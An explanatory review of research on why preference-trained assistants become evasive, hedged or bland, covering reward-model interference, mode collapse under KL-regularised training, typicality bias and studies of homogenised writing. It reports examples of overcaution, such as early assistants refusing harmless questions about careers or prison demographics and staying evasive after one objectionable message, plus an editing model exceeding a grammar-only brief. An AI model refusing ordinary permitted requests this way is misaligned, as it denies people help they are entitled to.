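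Bai and colleagues suggest that the combined reward model may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly. In that case, pooling the data is more like switching between two rewards than taking a weighted sum. The workers never judged the same pair of replies on both goals separately, so the data don't require a compromise on any particular prompt. A large network that classifies requests reliably would face little trade-off, while a small one that mistakes awkward questions for dangerous ones would give low scores to good answers to those questions. This explanation is a conjecture, and the experiments measured how well reward models predicted workers' choices, not how policies trained on them behaved.

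The conflict also seems specific to this pair of goals. When the researchers added a third kind of comparison, between summaries of articles, large reward models trained on all three predicted choices about summaries as well as models trained on summaries alone. They did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. If combining goals were harmful in itself, adding a third should have made the predictions less accurate.

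### A partial remedy

Bai and colleagues partly fixed their policies by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This changed how often the policy trained on each kind of request but kept both goals. They found that adjusting the balance could produce models that were extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or that almost always engaged.

The finished assistant was still sometimes evasive. When the researchers asked who the most beautiful person was, it replied that it had no criteria for deciding and no opinions on subjective matters. But when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, it firmly said no and explained why.

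The harmlessness goal did little visible damage on everyday requests. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations with an assistant, then asked workers to compare the writers' replies with the models'. Workers preferred the assistant trained on both goals to the writers 56% of the time, and the one trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The researchers cautioned against giving this result much weight, because many of the prompts were easy. In their other tests, workers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only models. The researchers attributed this partly to their data, but still expected a real tension between the two goals and expected caution to reduce performance somewhat.

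### A model that explains its objections

In December 2022, much the same team published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which attributed the evasiveness more directly to the workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper's more thorough remedy was to replace the workers' judgments of harm with those of an AI guided by a short list of written principles.

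The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. They gave it a red-team prompt, asked it to criticise its own reply according to one of the principles, and then asked it to rewrite the reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but after criticising its reply it advises against getting into the wifi because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four rewrites for each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a new model to imitate both the rewrites and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

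In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of replies to red-team prompts, and another model chose between them using a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The researchers still pooled the two goals by fitting one reward model to about 183,000 of these AI judgments and 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. They then trained the assistant on the reward model's scores. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the data, compared with about 31% of the main dataset in April. If a large share of harmlessness data were enough to make a model evasive, the new assistant should have been more evasive than the earlier one.

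Bai and colleagues reported that their new assistant was "virtually never evasive". When they asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, a comparison model trained on the old human labels replied that it could not respond to this content. The new assistant described racial bias in arrests, charges and sentencing. They supported their claim with many such samples rather than a count of refusals.

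Both models were trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning, so the mix of prompts cannot explain the difference. But they had different harmlessness labels and different starting models. The new assistant started from a model trained to imitate the rewrites, which were rarely evasive, while the comparison model started from one trained only to continue text. A policy stays partly tied to its starting model, so the rewrites may have mattered as much as the new labels, and neither explanation involves the number of objectives.

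The researchers also changed their evaluation by telling the workers who compared finished assistants to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. These instructions weren't used in training, but they probably lowered the comparison model's ratings. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Part of the new assistant's advantage in these ratings therefore probably comes from the stricter standard.

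The principles that guided the AI's choices never mention evasion, but several discourage preachy, condescending or over-reactive replies, and three include helpfulness along with harmlessness. The red-team workers had judged only harm, and a blank refusal is hard to beat on that measure alone. An explanation can be a better choice when the AI judge has to pick the most helpful, honest and harmless reply. The researchers may have reduced evasiveness partly by combining more goals within each judgment.

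### Inside the reward models

A more recent study, Tanwar and Atanasova's *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), gives the strongest evidence that the two goals do interfere with each other. Using Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, they trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both from each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each version with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models, and tested them on 17 sets of helpfulness tasks and 8 sets of harmlessness tasks.

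Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is retention. They took all the test items that at least one of the two specialised reward models got right and calculated the percentage that the combined model also got right. The average was 57% on the helpfulness tasks and 62% on the harmlessness tasks. They conclude that joint training loses much of what separate training achieves.

Retention sets a demanding standard, however. Two specialists with opposite habits will get nearly every item right between them, even if neither can tell a safe request from a dangerous one. The study's results on XSTest illustrate this:

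| Training | Scores the answer higher on safe prompts | Scores the refusal higher on unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% | 52.2% |
| Both goals | 63.9% | 86.1% | 75.0% |

Each specialist does little better than chance overall because it nearly always scores the same kind of reply higher. The combined reward model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but imperfectly. It would still reward a refusal on about a third of the safe prompts, which is enough to make a policy noticeably evasive, whereas the harmlessness specialist would do so on 94% of them.

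The harmlessness specialist also gave low scores to good answers on ordinary topics. In one set of tasks, reward models chose between an answer from the strong model GPT-4 Turbo and one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. The harmlessness specialist chose correctly only 18% of the time, compared with 88% for the combined reward model. A likely reason is the bad data found in the audit. If nearly half of the preferred replies in the red-team data are failures, a reward model trained only on that data can easily learn to prefer bad answers.

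Tanwar and Atanasova then searched the networks' neurons, the small units whose activity carries information through a model, for the source of the interference. For each goal, they listed the 10% of neurons most active on that goal's data. About half of the neurons on the two lists were the same, compared with 30% in a random selection. When the researchers switched off these shared neurons in the combined reward models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that appeared on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

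The researchers also tested whether the shared neurons help both goals. They copied the activity of these neurons from each specialist into the combined reward model and recorded whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction. A score of 1 means they always did and −1 means they never did. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5 and randomly chosen neurons scored 0.375, which supports the researchers' view that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, there was little sign of competition, with scores of −0.04 for the shared neurons and 0.09 for the random ones.

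Combining objectives seems to hurt larger models less, as it did in 2022, but the evidence is mixed. In one family of models, the combined reward model's accuracy on its own validation data was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. In the other family, GPT-2, the gap did not shrink with size.

The study did not train any policies, so it cannot show how much of this interference would affect a chatbot's answers. Because it also used the data that the auditors had found so poor, some of the conflict between neurons may come from comparisons that treat a confused reply as safe. Repeating the study on data in which good explanations rank above blank refusals would show how much of the conflict comes from the goals themselves.

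Tests of reward models trained on other data do not settle the matter. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models as judges of replies in 49 kinds of situation. Among the top ten, models that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off, but looking only at the top ten can create such a pattern, because a model that is weak on one goal can get there only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 models, accuracy at choosing between two replies on helpfulness correlates positively with accuracy on harmlessness, at about 0.7. The overall leader, GPT-4o, scored about 81% on each.

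### Is a bad balance still a fault of combining?

Someone who blames combining objectives could accept all of this and reply that a developer with only one goal has nothing to balance. The models did become evasive when the second goal was added. Those that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on helpfulness data alone refused at most 1.4% of even the unsafe prompts.

A developer who kept only the harmlessness goal would have had more refusals. The evasiveness came from that goal as the workers' choices had defined it, and adding helpfulness reduced it. Anthropic kept both goals in each of its remedies, changing the mix of prompts in April and the labels and starting model in December. If models trained for the same two goals can be either evasive or forthcoming, combining those goals is not enough to explain evasiveness. Later developers have trained models directly against needless refusals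 without giving up harmlessness.

The types of questions the models refused also support this view. A weighted sum should lead to a refusal when a helpful answer would do harm and the developer has put a high weight on harmlessness. But the comparison model in the December paper also refused to discuss the best career path for a woman, apparently because it mistook a sensitive subject for a dangerous request, even though many answers would have been both useful and safe.

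The objection is still partly right. A developer with two goals has to choose how many comparisons to collect for each, how to weight them and which prompts to train on, and Anthropic's researchers got some of these choices wrong at first. For requests that really are dangerous, better data cannot make the most useful answer safe. Combining the goals makes evasiveness possible and gives developers more ways to cause it by accident, but how evasive a model becomes depends heavily on the data and settings they choose.

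### Answers that engage and are still bland

Removing evasiveness did not make the answers distinctive. Asked the career question, the December assistant recommended "any career they are passionate about" and listed several fields. Asked whether one can trust Asians, it condemned the stereotype and then suggested therapy, much as the early policies had done. With too much training, it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. The researchers thought this was over-optimisation and reduced it by rewriting some of the principles and making the AI's preference labels less extreme. These changes again kept both goals in place.

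The experiments also provide little evidence about hedging. The April assistant ended an answer about fracking by calling it "a very divisive issue" and giving each side's main argument. The user had asked to hear all about fracking and had mentioned both jobs and the environment, so covering both sides may have been the right answer. Testing whether combining goals makes models hedge would require asking the same questions of models trained on each goal separately and counting the noncommittal answers. Neither Anthropic paper reports such a count.

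There is even less evidence here about variety. In December, the researchers had the impression that using more principles made the rewritten replies more diverse, but they did not measure this. In April, they had worried that RLHF would make their models' replies less varied, and so less useful for collecting new comparisons, so they let workers chat with several versions of the model at once. They described this loss of variety as a general tendency of reinforcement learning and did not connect it with having two goals.

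## The view that optimising any preference reward narrows output

If Anthropic's researchers were right that reinforcement learning itself reduces variety, training a model only to be helpful would still make it repetitive. Several later papers explain that this might happen because training turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often an answer appears, even with a single reward.

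### How small gaps grow

Suppose a model is asked for a joke about coffee. It tells one about a mugging 60% of the time and one about a sad espresso 40% of the time. Raters find the mugging joke slightly funnier, so its reward is 0.3 higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the mugging joke by exp(reward gap ÷ β). At β = 0.1 that is exp(3), or about 20, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 30 and the joke's share rises from 60% to 97%.

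A gap of 0.3 is a mild preference, since by the Bradley-Terry formula raters would pick the mugging joke only 57% of the time. The next table shows how the mugging joke's share depends on β, and how it would change if raters mildly preferred the espresso joke instead.

| β | Mugging joke's share, if raters prefer it | Espresso joke's share, if raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
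| 1 | 67% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The effect is just as strong with more answers. If a model starts with ten equally likely jokes whose rewards rise in steps of 0.1, training at β = 1 gives the best joke 15% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the best joke gets 63% and the top three get 95%. The chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 10% before training to 46% at β = 0.1.

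This calculation does not depend on the number of goals behind the reward. A gap of 0.3 has the same effect whether it comes from one question about funniness or from a weighted sum of five scores. Adding goals can widen or close a gap. In the painkiller example, equal weights closed it and left the policy unchanged.

### A target that is already narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) count a policy as varied if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. They show that the optimal policy, which training aims at, fails this test in two common situations, so better data, more computing power or a better training algorithm would not help.

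In one of them, the rewards differ and β is small. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, even though raters would choose it only 52% of the time.

In the other situation, all the good answers get the same reward, as when a program marks solutions to a mathematics problem right or wrong. Equal rewards cancel out of the formula, so the ratio between two correct answers stays as it was in the starting model. If that model wrote one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the best policy will too, at any β. This is a weaker kind of narrowness, because training removes the wrong answers but keeps whatever variety the starting model had among the right ones.

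Two good answers with different rewards can also end up equally common, but only at one value of β. In a small simulation, the researchers gave one answer a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, and made the first about 6.7 times as likely at the start. The two should then be level at

β = (1 − 0.75) ÷ ln(6.7) ≈ 0.13

The simulated policy favoured the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10, so a developer who tunes β is mostly choosing which answer dominates. Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty changes the shape of the target distribution but can leave it just as narrow, although some researchers had hoped the swap would preserve variety.

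All this describes the target of training, and a run that stops early, as Anthropic's did in 2022, can leave a model much more varied than that target. "Collapse" can also mean different things. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, because an answer with a probability of one in 10^43 meets that condition but will never appear in practice.

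A real network may also be unable to reach the ideal policy, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then does further damage. In an invented example, rewards are pass or fail and the network can reach only two policies. The first passes 98% of the time and is 1 nat from the starting model. The second repeats a few safe answers, passes 99.5% of the time and is 6 nats away. The second gets 0.015 more reward but a penalty 5β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below 0.003. The ideal policy would have kept the starting model's variety among passing answers, but here that variety is lost for a slightly higher pass rate. The paper presents this effect as a qualitative prediction.

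GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the rewards so that the target becomes varied. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and finds the answer above it that the starting model gives most often. Every other good answer receives the reward of this most common answer plus a bonus of β × ln(the most common answer's starting probability ÷ its own), which exactly offsets the difference in starting probability. If both coffee jokes pass the threshold, the espresso joke's bonus at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.04, and the best policy produces each joke half the time. The researchers report that this improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. The method no longer distinguishes a good answer from a slightly better one, which seems a reasonable trade-off for jokes.

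### Frequent answers get a bigger push

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes instead of its end point. They leave out the KL penalty and have the policy do nothing but maximise its average reward, also called its expected return. They define an answer's advantage as its reward minus the policy's current average. If training proceeds in very small steps and the policy picks from a fixed set of answers, then

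rate of change of ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability) = A's probability × A's advantage − B's probability × B's advantage

The push on each answer is the gap between its reward and the average reward, multiplied by the answer's probability, so common answers gain faster. Suppose a model tells a stock joke that earns a reward of 0.9 in 60% of its replies, a better joke that earns 1 in 10%, and jokes that earn 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.64. The push on the stock joke is 0.6 × 0.26, or 0.156, and the push on the better joke is 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036. At first, the stock joke therefore gains probability faster than the better one. Its push can grow as it becomes more common, and Sinha and colleagues describe the result as a rich-get-richer feedback loop.

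They argue that collapse follows even when the good answers have equal rewards, but the loop runs only while the policy still gives some worse answers. If every answer scores the same, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing. Suppose two equally good jokes start at 50% and 40% and a bad one at 10%. By the equation, when the bad joke has fallen to 1%, the good ones stand at about 61% and 38%. The drift continues after that, but slows as the bad joke becomes rarer. With a KL penalty, the best policy would have kept the two good jokes at their original ratio of five to four.

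The two arguments disagree about ties because of the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a penalty changes the objective. They later accept that a penalty opposes the collapse, though developers have to tune it carefully. Their result applies best to training with little or no penalty. It also assumes a small set of outcomes, whereas a language model builds its answers word by word, and a change to one answer affects many others.

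Their remedy divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the extra push, so the policy can settle where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Two jokes with rewards of 2 and 1, for example, would get probabilities of two thirds and one third. They tested the remedy on a grid with four equally good regions. A standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with an exploration bonus, while the corrected version found all four. The method estimates an answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a batch of samples. That works for grid squares and molecules, but two essays almost never match word for word, so a developer would first need a way to decide when two essays count as the same.

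### Raters who prefer the familiar

Neither argument depends on what the raters like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think that the raters' tastes matter a great deal. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The researchers therefore suspected a typicality bias in preference data, and they wrote the reward as

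reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability of the answer)

The starting probability measures how typical an answer is, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives familiar wording a high probability. α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

The bias raises the exponent above 1, so the more common of two equally good answers gains probability. Without the bias, their ratio would stay the same. If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, and starting probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Because typicality breaks ties between answers, it matters most for requests such as "tell me a joke", where many answers are about equally good.

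To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer rated more helpful tended to be the more probable one under a large model trained only to continue text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

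Those odds correspond to a reward gap of at least 0.35, slightly more than the gap that raised the mugging joke from 60% to 97%. The estimates of α cannot be used directly in the exponent, because the researchers calculated them from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A typical answer may also be clearer, better organised or closer to what the person wanted, and a rater who marks it as more helpful for those reasons isn't biased, so some of α probably reflects real merit. In a broader check on four preference datasets, five models trained only to continue text gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This agrees with the hypothesis, but here too the preferred answers may have been better, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the judgments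 instead of people.

### Asking for five jokes at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a way around the problem. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same pun about a mugging each time. They instead suggest asking for five jokes in one prompt, along with the probability of each. They reasoned that the most typical response is a stock joke when the prompt asks for one joke, but a varied set when it asks for a range of jokes.

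They tried several prompts on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of outputs. The averages across models were as follows:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five at once | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five at once, with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

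The full prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as the ordinary request did, and the researchers calculate that it recovered 66.8% of the variety the model had before its later training. Human judges also found the outputs more varied. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse.

Most of the improvement comes from asking for five answers. A plain list, without probabilities, accounts for about three fifths of the gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nine tenths for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them in up to 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all the answers, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well with either prompt.

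Either way, the trained models could still produce many of the missing jokes when asked for a list. This is evidence against the idea that preference training permanently erases variety. It is much weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for a list would get around the stock answer whatever had made that answer dominant.

### Training toward one side of a value

An experiment with only one goal can test whether a single goal is enough to narrow a model. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran such an experiment. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as collectivism versus individualism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made twelve runs per model and method.

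They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to imitate the chosen answers, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to the Llama model. They tested the models on questions left out of the training, including every question about work and family. Sometimes they asked only the question, and sometimes they also described one end of the value and told the model to answer accordingly.

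The models' unprompted answers soon became one-sided. Models trained by imitation chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. This happened at both ends of all six values, even where the model had leaned the other way, and the effect was about as strong on work and family as on familiar topics. It also spread to answers the models wrote in their own words, although they were trained only on multiple-choice questions.

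The models' loss of steerability is more surprising than their one-sided default, which they were trained to have. At the start, they could argue either side on request. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to take the other. In the DPO and RLHF runs, a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made this worse. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but that ability declined too.

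The researchers tested whether the models could still identify the other answer when they failed to give it. They showed a model a question with a description of one end of the value and asked which action matched. Performance on this task often fell about as fast as steerability, and when a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the right answer. They then trained the final Llama models briefly on the recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the one-sided default largely remained. As Dierking and colleagues point out, the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer from one to the other.

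This is good evidence that narrowing doesn't require competing goals, because each run had only one. However, the study did not include a model trained on several goals for comparison, and the researchers say their setup is not meant to represent commercial models, which combine many. Adding goals could therefore reduce or increase the narrowing.

The imitation runs also show that a model can narrow without a preference reward, but imitation doesn't always have this effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model matched more often than two people's answers did, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often for three of the four models. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. Imitation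 can therefore restore or remove variety, depending on how varied the training answers are. A standard preference reward resembles one-sided data in this respect, because it ranks answers and includes no target for how often each should appear.

### Setting a target for variety

Dierking and colleagues propose adding such a target. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear in answers to a given kind of question, for example half and half. Training then maximises the usual objective while keeping the model's mixture of perspectives close to the target. They prove that the best mixture is a compromise of a familiar form:

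share of a perspective ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − s) × (target share)^s

Here s runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how strictly the developer enforces the target. If ordinary training would produce one perspective 98% of the time and the target is 50%, then at s = 0.5 the two perspectives' shares are in the ratio √(0.98 × 0.5) to √(0.02 × 0.5), or 7 to 1, so the rarer perspective rises from 2% to 12.5%.

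In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, one language model selects the prompts that raise a given value and a second rates where each answer falls between that value's two ends. The trainer combines the ratings across prompts and penalises the policy if the overall distribution differs from the target. In a preliminary test with a small Llama model, the researchers rewarded one side of one value and set a target for a different value. The model became one-sided on the first and moved closer to the target on the second.

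The method would not remove every kind of sameness. The researchers also prove that the target changes only how often each perspective appears and leaves the distribution of answers within each perspective the same as under ordinary RLHF. A model could take the individualist side in half its replies and the collectivist side in the other half, and still open every individualist reply with the same sentence.

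### The dispute over a favourite number

People argued about whether RLHF narrows models well before most of this work. In 2022 a researcher who writes as janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong, describing the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older model without the extra training spread its choices fairly evenly. janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title.

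Janus then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. The observations stood, but they came from a model that OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback data with what it called a "similar but slightly different training method".

A reply from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and on some prompts this model's next word was less predictable than an untuned model's. The reply suggested that the KL penalty might protect RLHF models from mode collapse. OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, a method that usually doesn't include such a penalty.

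One commenter was unconvinced, having spent hours failing to get a usable Japanese poem out of text-davinci-003. Its attempts were all "hopelessly Hallmarkesque", while the older text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily. The commenter suspected that the reply relied on the wrong measure, because a model can have many choices for its next word and still produce similar text every time.

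The commenter had in mind an anecdote in janus's post that came from the researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI had once accidentally over-optimised a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and it steered every story towards a wedding party. Once it broke off a story and started a new one about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand, but it describes a model that was trained on a single reward and produced very little variety, a problem that counting likely next words might well have missed. The dispute never established that RLHF is worse than other kinds of fine-tuning. To find out whether it is, later researchers have had to trace variety through each stage of training.

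### Why bland answers in particular?

The exponential formula amplifies whatever scores slightly higher. If raters mildly preferred gloomy jokes, it would produce a model that told almost nothing else, but users probably wouldn't call that model bland. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained were extremely predictable but always took a side. Amplifying small differences in score can therefore explain why a model's replies resemble one another, but not why they would all be evasive, hedged or generic.

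Typicality bias could explain why output narrows towards a generic style. If raters slightly prefer familiar wording, optimisation will amplify that preference and favour stock phrases over unusual ones on every topic. The bias is a weaker explanation for evasiveness, which Anthropic's researchers traced to how their workers had judged harm. It might produce hedging, but only if noncommittal answers are typical, and much of the text on the internet takes firm positions.

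Gwern's note *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that one style can also spread through training data. So much ChatGPT text is now online, and so many developers train their own models on it, that even models without RLHF pick up its style. That would explain why different companies' models sound alike, but not how the style arose.

The amplification argument is also compatible with the view that combining goals makes answers bland. If a safe, middling answer has the highest total score, a model trained with a low β will give it almost every time, and both the goals and the optimisation will have contributed. To separate the effect of typicality bias from that of the goals, a developer could train two models on the same comparisons, subtract the estimated typicality term from one model's reward, and compare their prose. *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't provide this test because it changes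 the prompt, not the reward.

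## How bland models are, and at which stage of training it appears

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models that researchers trained for experiments. Others have studied the assistants people actually use, measuring how often answers repeat one another, how often the assistants avoid taking a side, and how similar they make different people's writing. A few have followed one model through training to find the stage at which its variety disappears.

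### Repetition within and between models

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions that people had asked a chatbot and that have no single right answer. More than half asked for some kind of creative writing. The researchers picked 100 of the questions and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times.

A network turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, although the settings already allowed a lot of randomness. A more aggressive sampling method, designed to increase variety, only reduced that share to 61%.

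Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for a phone case.

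These scores make it hard to tell how much more repetitive the models are than people. Random pairs of answers had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different questions, and Jiang and colleagues warn against using them as a baseline for answers to the same question. Fifty copywriters describing the same phone case would overlap too, and people compared time to a river long before chatbots existed. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment included a human baseline, and the models repeated themselves more than people did.

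### Reward models where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also gathered 25 people's judgments on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, whereas preference datasets usually have only a few per item. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from language models, AI judges and six leading reward models matched the average human rating much less closely for answers that people rated about equally, and for answers that divided the raters.

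Part of this drop is a statistical effect of how the answers are selected. If a researcher keeps only answers with similar human ratings, little variation remains for any score to match. Answers that divide the raters also tend to have middling average ratings, so those averages vary little too.

A reward model that scores equally good answers differently could still make a model's answers much less varied. Suppose people like the river and the weaver equally, but the reward model scores the river slightly higher. With a small β, training would amplify this error until the policy nearly always chose the river, however many goals the developer had.

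### Neutral essays

The evidence on hedging is thinner. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 27 had the model write a large part of the essay, and the rest used it lightly or not at all. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

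The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The study also used only one question, to which "it depends" is a reasonable answer.

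In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had three newer models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. The edits moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for the cars, rather than simply making them more neutral. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, removed the "perhaps". Gemini, by contrast, added a remark about the cars' "complex dual potential" to another student's introduction.

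AI help was associated with more neutral essays on one subject and more one-sided essays on another. This doesn't fit a general shift towards neutrality very well, although writing an essay and editing one are different tasks. A simpler possible explanation for the neutral essays is Lambert's point that developers deliberately train models not to express strong opinions.

### Prose that could be anyone's

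The same edits made the essays less personal. When the models could improve an essay however they chose, they cut its pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI makes different people's writing more alike. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, draws on more than 880,000 texts, mostly computer science abstracts, local news articles and Reddit stories from 2018 to 2024. In all three groups, the complexity of writing varied less from writer to writer after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may explain only part of this, because the abstracts had been growing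 more alike before it appeared, and for local news the researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and later changes in variety.

The paper's best-known figure, a reported fall of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a much smaller experiment. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical distance from the mean fell by about 11% to 29%. With the two main prompts, variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and source. It rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though possibly by chance.

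Two writers can use equally complex sentences and still sound very different, so another of the paper's experiments is better evidence of generic style. The researchers trained software to guess writers' age, sex, politics or personality from their texts, then tested it on AI rewrites. It guessed every trait less well from the rewrites than from the originals. For age group, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and random guessing would have scored 0.24. The models seem to have made the writers sound more alike, but not neutral, since the software more often took the rewrites for the work of older people, men and Democrats.

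### Are newer assistants less templated?

Several of these models are now old, and at least one experienced reader thinks their successors are less bland. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist (2026) found older chat models strikingly "mode-collapsed" compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older models' answers felt more generic and varied less in sentence and paragraph length, as if the writer were "merely going through the motions". The newer models would suddenly change direction or try something completely different.

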